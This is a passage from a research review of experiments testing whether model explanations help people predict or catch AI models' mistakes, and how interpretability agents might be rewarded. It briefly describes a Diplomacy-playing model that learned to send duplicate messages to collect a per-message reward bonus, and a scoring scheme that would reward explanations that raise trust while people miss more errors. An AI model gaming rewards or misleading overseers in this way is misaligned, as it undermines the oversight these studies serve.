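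Cue words also leave readers to work out what the words have in common. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), a small qualitative study, found that people's interpretations of highlighted words were often speculative and varied from person to person. When a language model suggested broader patterns behind the words, eight participants began to reason about those patterns instead. This is promising for written explanations, although people can reason about patterns without predicting the model correctly.

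### Heat maps that helped, and some that didn't

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested heat maps that mark the parts of an image a model relied on, and found the clearest gains. Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk for three experiments. About 240 passed the screening in each experiment, or roughly 30 per condition. Unlike Hase and Bansal, they put each person in only one condition, so practice could not explain a difference between groups.

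In each of three rounds, readers studied five images with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new images. They could look back at the studied images, but the test images had no heat maps. Each of six groups saw heat maps from a different method. A seventh group saw no maps, and an eighth saw placebo maps, which marked whatever was visually conspicuous in an image and were made without using the model.

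The first target model classified images as huskies or wolves, but it relied on the background (snow or grass) rather than the animal. The second classified leaves from two plant families that most people can't tell apart. The third was a general image classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The husky/wolf and fox models were wrong on half of the items, so knowing the animals didn't help people predict the models' answers.

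The table gives readers' accuracy averaged over the three rounds, with p-values for the methods that did significantly better than no map.

| What readers studied | Husky or wolf (%) | Leaves (%) | Foxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heat map | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Placebo map | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Saliency | 65.6 | 84.8 (p = .004) | 60.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 (p = .03) | 58.7 |
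| SmoothGrad | 74.0 (p = .034) | 85.0 (p = .007) | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 (p < .001) | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 (p = .01) | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy on the husky model by about 21 points. The model's rule was simple, and a heat map could show it directly by highlighting the snow. On the leaves, the best maps added 8 to 10 points. The placebo maps produced no comparable gain, so the improvement didn't come just from readers paying more attention when they had something extra to look at. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for this is weak, since on the leaves the placebo group did slightly better than the group without maps.

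None of the maps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heat map shows which parts of an image affected the model's answer but not what about those parts mattered. A map might mark a fox's ears without showing whether pointed or broad ears make the model answer "kit fox". They found that the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The maps' scores on a standard measure of faithfulness did not predict which ones would help, and if anything, the more faithful maps were slightly less useful.

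A description in words could say which feature of the ears matters, which is one reason to hope for more from written explanations.

### Language models and written explanations

*INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that answers questions about text classifiers in a dialogue, using several kinds of explanation. Participants read the explanations for an input and then guessed the classifier's output. Accuracy was 94.74% with written rationales and at least 84% with every other kind. These figures can't show whether the explanations helped, because nobody took the test without them. The study was also small, with six participants who each judged nine inputs, and four of the six had worked on the paper. Label leakage is also likely. The paper's sample rationale for a hateful tweet is that it contains several insults about a person's body, which would lead any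 reader to guess "hate speech".

*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) compared how well people predicted the output of programs that try to recognize AI-written text before and after seeing explanations made with LIME, Anchor and SHAP, another method that scores the parts of an input. Predictions improved with SHAP and Anchor, though not significantly. With LIME, people did 13.12% worse than before (p = .006). Yet they rated LIME the most useful, and tended to agree that its explanations would help them do better in the second round.

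People may treat the steps a reasoning model writes before it answers as an explanation of the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps matter. They took texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written while solving simple math problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the deleted one counted as a cause. For each of 50 questions, 80 people with university degrees chose among four earlier sentences, only one of which was a cause. The participants could also see what the later sentence would become without the cause.

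Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time. Neither education nor experience with AI made a difference.

The questions were harder than they sound. One problem states that James runs 60 meters per sprint, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." An earlier sentence that repeats the 60 meters is the natural choice, but deleting it changed nothing because the model could still read the number in the problem. A person could understand the model's arithmetic and still miss this. The study also had no control group without the reasoning text, so the result shows that people misread what drives the next sentence, but not that the text fails to help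 them predict the final answer.

Hong and Roth's 2026 experiment is the closest to a direct test of a language model's written explanations. The same people predicted GPT-4's answers to edited questions before and after reading its explanation. The questions came from StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions that require indirect reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The 28 readers were student volunteers, from bachelor's to doctoral level. Most used language models heavily, but only two knew explainable AI in depth. They had to answer every item, rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and write a sentence or so on how they made their guess.

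The overall rise from 61.4% to 63.4% is about 15 more correct answers out of 700. Hong and Roth report no confidence interval. A rough calculation that treats all answers as independent puts the change between −3 and +7 points, which is compatible with a modest benefit or none. Practice may also account for part of the change, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment. In their abstract, Hong and Roth describe the improvement as consistent for both people and simulated readers, which is too strong for the human results.

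After readers saw GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence that they could predict its behavior rose from 3.21 to 4.38, although their predictions hardly improved.

Their comments suggest that an explanation helped when readers could find a criterion in it and apply it to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned a national program of free or cheaper lunches for eligible students. A reader who was then asked about school lunches concluded that few students have a guaranteed lunch and predicted the answer from that. In other cases, the edit changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention, and the reader had to guess. Sometimes a persuasive detail led readers to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a reader took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

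Hong and Roth gave the same task to two simulated readers, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1. Explanations seemed to help them much more than they helped people. Averaged over explanations from three target models, the gain was about 31 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. But the simulated readers, unlike the people, could decline to guess, and declining counted as a wrong answer. On one set of questions, explanations raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 62.2% to 80.7%, largely because it guessed on 91% of questions instead of 74.5%. When it guessed, it was right 83.5% of the time without explanations and 88.6% with them. Some rows in the full results also have more correct answers than guesses, which is impossible under this scoring, so the exact gains are somewhat uncertain.

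The simulated readers' predictions also often differed from the human ones. The table compares them by kind of edit.

| Kind of edit | People correct, without → with explanation (%) | GPT-4.1 agrees with people, without → with explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New question by GPT-3.5 | 56 → 54 | 56 → 60 |
| New question by GPT-4 | 46 → 47 | 44 → 54 |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | 58 → 58 | 64 → 74 |
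| Background assumption reversed | 36 → 40 | 34 → 60 |
| Supporting facts added | 76 → 82 | 66 → 48 |
| Key term replaced | 76 → 80 | 60 → 48 |
| Word such as "all" weakened or strengthened | 82 → 84 | 72 → 52 |

Averaged over the seven kinds, GPT-4.1 made the same prediction as people about 57% of the time, both with and without explanations. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with people slightly more often, about 60% of the time, so a more capable simulated reader does not necessarily predict more like a person. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* found only small gains for simulated readers in a different kind of test, which is another reason not to assume that the large gains in this test are typical.

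### Who gained, and from what

Only the heat maps of the husky and leaf classifiers clearly helped people predict a model in these experiments. The husky model followed one simple rule that readers could see in one picture and apply to the next. Most of the explanations that failed left readers with more to work out, such as how a hundred words add up or what matters about a fox's ears. A written explanation that states a rule might avoid this problem, and Hong and Roth's readers did seem to benefit when they found a criterion they could apply. But most of the explanations in these experiments covered single decisions. The list of cue words came closest to a general description, and it helped people edit reviews but not predict outputs.

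Who reads the explanation probably matters too, but the evidence is poor. The larger experiments mostly used crowd workers, who had between a few minutes and a couple of hours to learn about the model. None tested auditors or interpretability researchers, who would have more practice at turning explanations into predictions and are the likely users of an agent's reports.

It is still unclear whether written explanations help people predict what language models will do. Feldhus and colleagues had no control condition, and Hong and Roth's sample was too small to distinguish a useful gain from no gain. The evidence that heat maps and highlighted words don't help is stronger, but it mostly rules out large benefits. If an interpretability agent's explanations improved readers' accuracy by three or four points, most of these experiments would not have detected it.

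## Whether explanations help people catch and correct a model's mistakes

A reader can predict the refund model's refusals without noticing which ones are unfair. A support worker who knows the refund policy still has to think to check a refusal against it. If she assumes the model detected a problem she missed, she will let the refusal stand. Researchers call this over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

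### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested prediction and correction in the same people. In four experiments, 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a linear formula with a fixed weight for each apartment feature. One version used only the number of bathrooms, at $350,000 each, and the floor area, at $1,000 per square foot. Another used eight features. The two versions almost always predicted the same prices. Some people saw the weights and others didn't.

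In the first experiment, people guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because its formula doesn't account for how many bathrooms are useful in a one-bedroom apartment.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its outputs, while those who saw all eight weights were the worst. For the three-bathroom apartment, however, people who saw the weights of either model stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who saw no weights (p = .003). The result was the same in the second experiment, which used lower prices more typical of the United States.

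Someone who knows that the model adds $350,000 for a bathroom can work out the model's price, but she can't tell from the weight whether a third bathroom is worth that much, so it is unsurprising that the weights failed to help. Why they did harm is less clear. People who correctly predicted the inflated price may have then stuck to it, or the numbers may have distracted them from the odd layout.

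In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and the harm from showing the weights disappeared. The harm came back in the fourth experiment, which used only the two-feature model and did not ask people to guess its prediction, so they had no guess of their own to stick to. It disappeared again when people saw a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights probably overloaded people with information. This fits the results, but they inferred it from people's price estimates and did not measure people's attention.

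A reward based on prediction would have favored showing the two-feature model's weights, even though this made people worse at correcting its largest errors.

### When people already know the model is wrong

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) told crowd workers that an image classifier had mislabeled a picture, so the workers didn't have to notice the error themselves. The workers were given the correct label and asked which of five other labels the classifier had chosen. Some also saw five heat maps of the picture, made with three different methods.

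The maps lowered accuracy. In the better-controlled of two experiments, which used 200 pictures and separate groups of workers, people were right 63% of the time with the maps and 73% without them (p < .01). When the classifier had confused two things that look alike, accuracy was 66% with the maps and 84% without.

The maps had little chance to help because Shen and Huang drew the four wrong options at random from about 1,000 labels, so a worker could often pick the label that best matched the picture. This doesn't explain why workers did worse with the maps, but seeing five different maps at once may have confused them.

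### Finding a faulty model

An auditor often has to judge a whole model rather than a single output. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's labels and heat maps, then rated how likely they would be to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

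People firmly rejected models that gave obviously wrong labels, and most said they did so because of the labels. They were less sure about a model that relied on the picture's background. Its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 with the three kinds of heat map, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Most people noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Since everyone saw heat maps, the experiment can't show how people would have rated the models without them.

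A larger experiment added this control. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues had 200 people rate dog classifiers. Some of the classifiers relied on a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Half of the groups were warned about such cues. People saw either only the model's predictions or one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad, which produces heat maps; TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes; or influence functions, which rank the training examples by their effect on an output. The table shows the median ratings.

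| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked without a warning, and that only TCAV led people to reject the faulty model when they were warned. The median ratings are slightly more encouraging. Even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty model a 3, which is too high to keep it off the market but a point lower than they gave the sound model. People who saw only predictions rated the two models the same.

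One difficulty is that the inputs an auditor looks at may not contain the spurious cue. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays by relying on a hospital's tag. If her X-rays don't have the tag, a heat map can't highlight it. In their automated tests, heat maps also sometimes highlighted a tag that the model didn't use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more hopeful view of whether some methods can reveal unknown cues.

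An interpretability agent might do better because it can run its own experiments, for example by adding tags to X-rays, and report in words which cue the model uses. The reader would then only have to judge whether the model should be using that cue.

### Deciding with an AI's advice

Several earlier studies had found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that makes people defer to such an AI will improve their decisions, whether or not they understand the AI.

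Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge beer or book reviews, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. On the review tasks, they paid a bonus that nobody could earn by always following the AI, to discourage blind agreement.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either. People who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that most influenced the answer, reached 88%, not a significant difference (p = .24). Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

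On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer improved people's decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so the effects largely canceled out. On the book reviews, explanations helped when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot its mistakes there without help.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final decisions were no more accurate.

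The explanations for the law questions were short arguments written by people, including arguments for wrong answers. Of all the explanations in these experiments, they most resemble the prose that language models now write. In Hong and Roth's study, people who read GPT-4's explanations became much more confident but hardly any better at predicting, so explanations from language models may well increase over-reliance too.

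### Checking an exact description

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) gave people exact rules, which removes one possible cause of these failures, that the explanations described the model badly. The rules limited what a robot could do in a game of capture the flag, and they were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true and when. The 62 participants had to decide whether the rules were valid (every plan that obeyed them would win), allowed a losing plan, or could not be satisfied by any plan.

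Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half of the sets of rules were valid. Participants leaned toward that answer, and they were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to consider every plan the rules allowed.

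Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference, although people preferred the English version. People who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but the 13 most familiar with them were as confident when wrong as when right.

An agent's description of a model's general behavior could fail in the same way. Even if every sentence is true and easy to read, the reader still has to work out what the model might do that the company wouldn't want.

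### When checking is cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where explanations helped. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and the path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

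Over-reliance here is the percentage of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted. In the first study, with 340 people, highlighted paths reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 × 50 squares, but not in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as a choice, often an unconscious one, between the effort of checking and the risk of being wrong. A simple formula captures most of the idea. Let $p$ be the chance that the AI is wrong, $v$ the value of getting the right answer instead, and $c$ the cost of the cheapest way to check. If checking always finds the error, it is worth the effort when:

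$$p \times v > c$$

Suppose $p$ is 20% and a right answer is worth 50 cents to someone, so checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If solving a small maze takes 5 cents of effort, she will check the AI's answer even without an explanation. If solving a large maze takes 40 cents of effort, she will accept the AI's answer without checking. A highlighted path that takes 5 cents of effort to check would lead her to check the answer to the large maze, but she would check the answer to the small one anyway.

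Later studies supported this account. Over-reliance fell more when explanations were easier to check, and a highlighted path is easier to check than written directions such as "left, up, right, up". It also fell when people could earn more for correct answers. But explanations didn't help in the medium mazes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that they would help there too.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) makes the stronger claim that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they make the AI's answer easier to verify, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification. This fits many of the failures. A book or beer review takes about 17 seconds to judge, so highlighted words save little effort. Checking an argument about a law school question probably takes nearly as much thought as answering it. The weights in the apartment model gave people no way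 to check whether a price was reasonable.

Other results fit this account less well. If easier reading made checking easier, the English version of Siu and colleagues' rules should have helped, unless most of the effort goes into working out what the rules allow. The account also doesn't explain why heat maps worsened the performance of Shen and Huang's workers, who had no AI answer to accept or reject. Most of these experiments didn't measure the effort of checking, so it is easy to fit the account to their results afterwards. The maze studies are better evidence because they deliberately varied that effort.

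Fok's claim also seems too strong, because an explanation can help by telling people which answers to check as well as by making each check faster. Someone who has learned that the husky classifier relies on snow still can't verify an answer any faster, but she knows to double-check its answer for any animal in the snow.

### Correction as a reward

Unlike a reward based on prediction, a reward based on how well readers correct the target model requires outputs already known to be wrong. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes earlier tests that met this requirement by using a model with a known bug. In some, readers judged that model, and a control group saw only its predictions. In others, readers chose between it and a bug-free model. An agent rewarded on such tests might only get better at finding the kinds of bugs that experimenters plant.

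The obvious score, the accuracy of readers' final decisions, can also reward the wrong thing. Let $e$ be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong outputs that readers correct, and $f$ the share of right outputs that they mistakenly change. Their final accuracy is:

$$(1 - e)(1 - f) + e\,d$$

Suppose the refund model is wrong on 10% of requests (all numbers are invented). Without an explanation, readers correct 30% of its errors and wrongly overturn 10% of its right decisions, for an accuracy of 84%. A reassuring explanation makes them trust the model more, so they correct only 10% of its errors and wrongly overturn 5% of its right decisions. Their accuracy rises to 86.5%, so the agent earns a reward even though its explanation made people miss more errors.

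Using equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, as Hase and Bansal did, would fix this example. Accuracy would fall from 60% to 52.5%, and the explanation would lose reward. But finding 50 wrong outputs at a 10% error rate requires reviewing about 500 requests. Readers who realize that half of the outputs are wrong may also become more suspicious than they would be at work.

The score also depends on both the quality of the explanation and the reader's skill. A control group shows how well similar readers do without the explanation, but the same explanation can help one reader and mislead another. For example, a new employee who reads explanation A might conclude that the company has a rule against refunding customers who mention lawyers. In the experiments above, pay, warnings and training all affected how well people caught errors.

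Even with the right readers, a correction reward does not necessarily favor explanations of how the model works. The highlighted path in the maze helped people because they could check it against the walls, and it would have helped just as much if the AI had guessed the exit and drawn the path afterwards. Such an explanation may be enough for a support worker deciding one refund, but an auditor needs to know how the model will treat requests nobody has seen yet.

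## Testing explanations of a model's internal parts

Many interpretability agents describe what an internal part of a model responds to, rather than explaining the model's decisions. Researchers usually test such a description by having a reader use it to predict when the part will respond.

The simplest part to describe is a neuron, a unit that outputs a number called an activation for each piece of the input. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often describe features instead, each of which ideally has one recognizable meaning. They extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands.

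Suppose a researcher finds a feature in the refund model and describes it as "mentions of lawyers or legal action". To test the description, she gives it to a reader along with some new requests and asks how strongly the feature will activate on each. If the reader predicts $p_i$ for request $i$ and the true activation is $a_i$, a common score is the Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})(a_i - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}}$$

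Here $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{a}$ are averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and a score near 0 means they are about as good as guesses.

A high score is evidence that the description fits the feature, but not that the model refuses refunds to customers who mention lawyers. The model might detect the mention of a lawyer without using it to decide on the refund, so a reader who predicts this feature perfectly may be no better than anyone else at predicting refund decisions.

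### What people can predict about neurons and features

Some of the most careful tests with people used image classifiers. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested feature visualizations, which are images that an algorithm generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Participants studied either these or, as a baseline, ordinary photographs that activate the same unit strongly. They then chose which of two new images would activate the unit. They were right 82% of the time with the visualizations and 92% with the photographs, compared with 50% for guessing.

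A follow-up by the same group, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), gave participants a harder task. They chose which of two squares, each covering a different part of a photograph, changed the unit's activation more. They were right 60% of the time without an explanation, presumably because covering the main object is usually a good guess. Feature visualizations raised this to 68%, and simpler alternatives such as example photographs raised it to 66% or 67%. So people who can recognize the kind of image a unit responds to may still have only a rough idea of what in the image causes the response.

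For language models, the standard test comes from OpenAI's *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 read text excerpts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a description. GPT-4 then simulated a reader by predicting the neuron's activations on other text from the description alone. The score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, only a little over 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. People mainly judged the descriptions, and they tended to prefer those with higher scores. This gives the score some support but doesn't show that people could have made the predictions themselves.

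*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested people's predictions, but for only two features of an image model. Sixteen participants looked at images that activated each feature, wrote down what they thought it responded to, and then predicted its activations on new images. Most correctly identified the features as "branches" and "water", but their predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.51 and 0.63 on average, and the scores varied widely from person to person. A language model working from written captions of the images scored 0.66 and 0.88. People can evidently name a feature correctly without being able to predict accurately how strongly it will respond to a given image.

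The best result with human readers is for a system that retrieves medical literature to answer questions. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the system's representations of questions and passages. For each feature, a small language model read the five passages and five questions that activated it most strongly, plus two passages that didn't activate it, and wrote a description. Five medical experts then read descriptions of 30 features and rated whether each feature would activate on a given passage, from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes"). Half the passages activated the feature. The experts' average ratings correlated with the right answers at r = 0.81 and gave the correct answer for 27 of the 30 passages. In all three errors, the experts missed an activation.

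This is strong evidence that some descriptions work for people, but it comes from favorable conditions. Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, out of roughly 3,000. Averaging five experts' answers also cancels out some of their mistakes, and with only 30 passages, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 74% to 97%. When a small language model replaced the experts on a much wider set of features, it reached a correlation of only 0.44. The correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other collections of medical text that were not used to write the descriptions.

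With this simulated reader, a plain list of typical words scored about as well as the written description (0.439 versus 0.440). An agent rewarded on this test would have no incentive to write anything better than a word list.

The redrafting agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* already uses activation tests. For each description, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the description is right and 12 similar prompts that should not. In one case, the original description was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, and the redrafts added that the text had to be informal French.

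The overall evidence for redrafting is weaker than it looks, because each original description was ranked against up to four redrafts. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, a redraft ranked above the original for 79% of features. If there were four redrafts and all five descriptions were equally good, a random ranking would put a redraft first 80% of the time.

### From activations to outputs

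How much a reader can learn about a model's outputs from its activations depends on how the model uses them. The connection is direct in Bouchacourt and Brison's system, which ranks passages by how closely their features match those of the question. For a question about what laboratory monitoring newborns need while taking retinoids, a class of drugs related to vitamin A, the system ranked a passage about acne patients 4th and a passage that contained the answer 23rd. The features for laboratory tests, retinoids and surveillance all favored the acne passage, and only the infant health feature favored the passage with the answer. Someone who could predict these four activations would understand this mistake and could predict similar ones.

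In a large language model, a feature's activation passes through many more layers before it can affect an output, and it may have no effect. Researchers can check by steering, which means changing the activation and observing the output. The agent that found the French feature can run this check when a user asks, but by default it ranks descriptions without steering. Training an agent on that default ranking would reward accurate descriptions of features whether or not those features affect the model's behavior.

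### Predicting how a Diplomacy player changed

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether feature descriptions help people predict something about a model's behavior. They trained a language model, Qwen3-235B, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. They wanted to know how its play changed over 25 rounds of training.

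Yan and colleagues ran the game transcripts through a different model, Google's Gemma 3, and recorded which of Gemma's features became more or less common as training progressed. They did not look inside the model that was playing, so the features served as labels for what was in the text. A language model described the features and grouped similar ones, which gave hypotheses such as "the agent increasingly adopts an imperial persona with royal titles". For comparison, language models also summarized the games and proposed hypotheses from the summaries, without using features.

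Three developers of the game environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each came from. They judged, yes or no, whether each hypothesis was helpful enough to explore further and whether it was clear enough to apply to new examples.

Yan and colleagues then tested whether each hypothesis helped a reader tell which of two excerpts came from later in training. Each excerpt was 250 tokens long (somewhat under 200 words), one from the first five rounds of training and the other from the last five. Three language models took the test with and without each hypothesis. Then 32 volunteers took it on 18 hypotheses. Each volunteer judged five pairs of excerpts unaided, then the same five with a hypothesis for each.

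| Source of the hypotheses | Experts: helpful | Experts: clear | Significantly helped language models | Raised people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of games | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Groups of features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 | Not tested |

The experts liked the hypotheses from summaries best, but only one of the six that people tried raised their accuracy. On average, the six lowered it by about 17 percentage points, while the 12 hypotheses from groups of features raised it by about 9. Across all 18, the average change was almost zero.

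People's accuracy varied widely depending on which hypothesis they read. They were right every time when they read that the agent increasingly divides the map into "your area" and "my area", compared with about 48% of the time unaided. The hypothesis about imperial personas brought them to 83%. People who read that the agent struggles less with the tool for submitting orders as training goes on were wrong every time.

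None of these individual figures is reliable. The volunteers gave 277 answers in total, only about eight per hypothesis once the unaided answers are excluded. Yan and colleagues say they compared answers to the same pairs with and without a hypothesis, but they calculated every change by subtracting the same overall baseline of about 48%. A hypothesis whose pairs happened to be easy would therefore look helpful. Still, the results vary more across hypotheses than guessing would normally produce with so few answers, so some hypotheses probably helped people and others probably misled them.

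The test also favored the hypotheses in one way, because the researchers picked excerpts where the relevant feature was active. For example, if a later excerpt was chosen because the agent called itself an emperor, a reader who knows that imperial talk increases can identify the later excerpt from that alone. But some pairs for the hypothesis about foreign languages contained no foreign language, and accuracy with that hypothesis was 20%. Most hypotheses from summaries concerned patterns that take a whole game to see, such as early elimination, so a reader can't check them with two short excerpts.

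A hypothesis that fails this test may therefore be true and worth knowing. For instance, the features revealed that the agent had learned to send duplicate messages because the reward included a small bonus for each message. It had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Anyone responsible for the training run would want to know this, even if it doesn't help them date an excerpt.

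Yan and colleagues also put ten hypotheses into the instructions of a model that had not trained on the game. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report p = .006 for ten games per condition, but their means and spreads give that value only with 20 games per condition. With ten, p would be about .06, so this is only suggestive evidence that the hypotheses describe good play.

### Testing tools that read activations

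The Diplomacy features came from a model that only read the transcripts. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read the target model's own activations help a reader predict that model's behavior. The test items came from CHIVE, a procedure in which an AI agent looks for odd behavior in a model and runs experiments to find the cause.

CHIVE starts with prompts, mostly from real users, and samples 30 responses to each from the target model. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, flags a behavior that seems unexpected and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response. It then edits the prompt in different ways, as in counterfactual simulation, and measures how much each edit changes the rate of the behavior across 30 new responses.

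In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when it actually returns values from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b` and left the rest of the code unchanged, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

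Each experiment can become a claim that a particular edit changes the rate of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and excluded anything in between. The gap matters because, with 30 responses per prompt, chance can easily move a rate by 10 points or more. The false claims are also plausible, since the agent had selected each of those edits as promising enough to test. A separate model described each edit without access to its result, so that the wording wouldn't reveal the answer. The researchers also removed edits that changed several things at once and results that another agent could not reproduce.

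The readers in this test were AI agents. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that each of 1,294 claims about Gemma was true. In the control condition, it saw only the claim and the transcript. In the other conditions, it could also use one of three tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The reader chose a part of the transcript and asked whatever it liked.
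- A natural-language autoencoder is a model trained to put an activation into words. The reader chose up to 32 positions in the text and received a description for each.
- A sparse autoencoder returned the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 positions, with their descriptions.

The reader could not edit the prompt or the activations, because it could then have run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result.

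Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as readers. Each score in the table is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect reader would score 1.

| What the reader had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
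| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any reader, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when readers could use the tools more or less often. An AI agent spent a night trying to improve each tool's instructions and settings, but this did not produce a gain either.

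The tools did affect the readers' answers. The natural-language autoencoder changed Claude's answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly toward "this edit will have no effect". Accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on the false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on the true ones.

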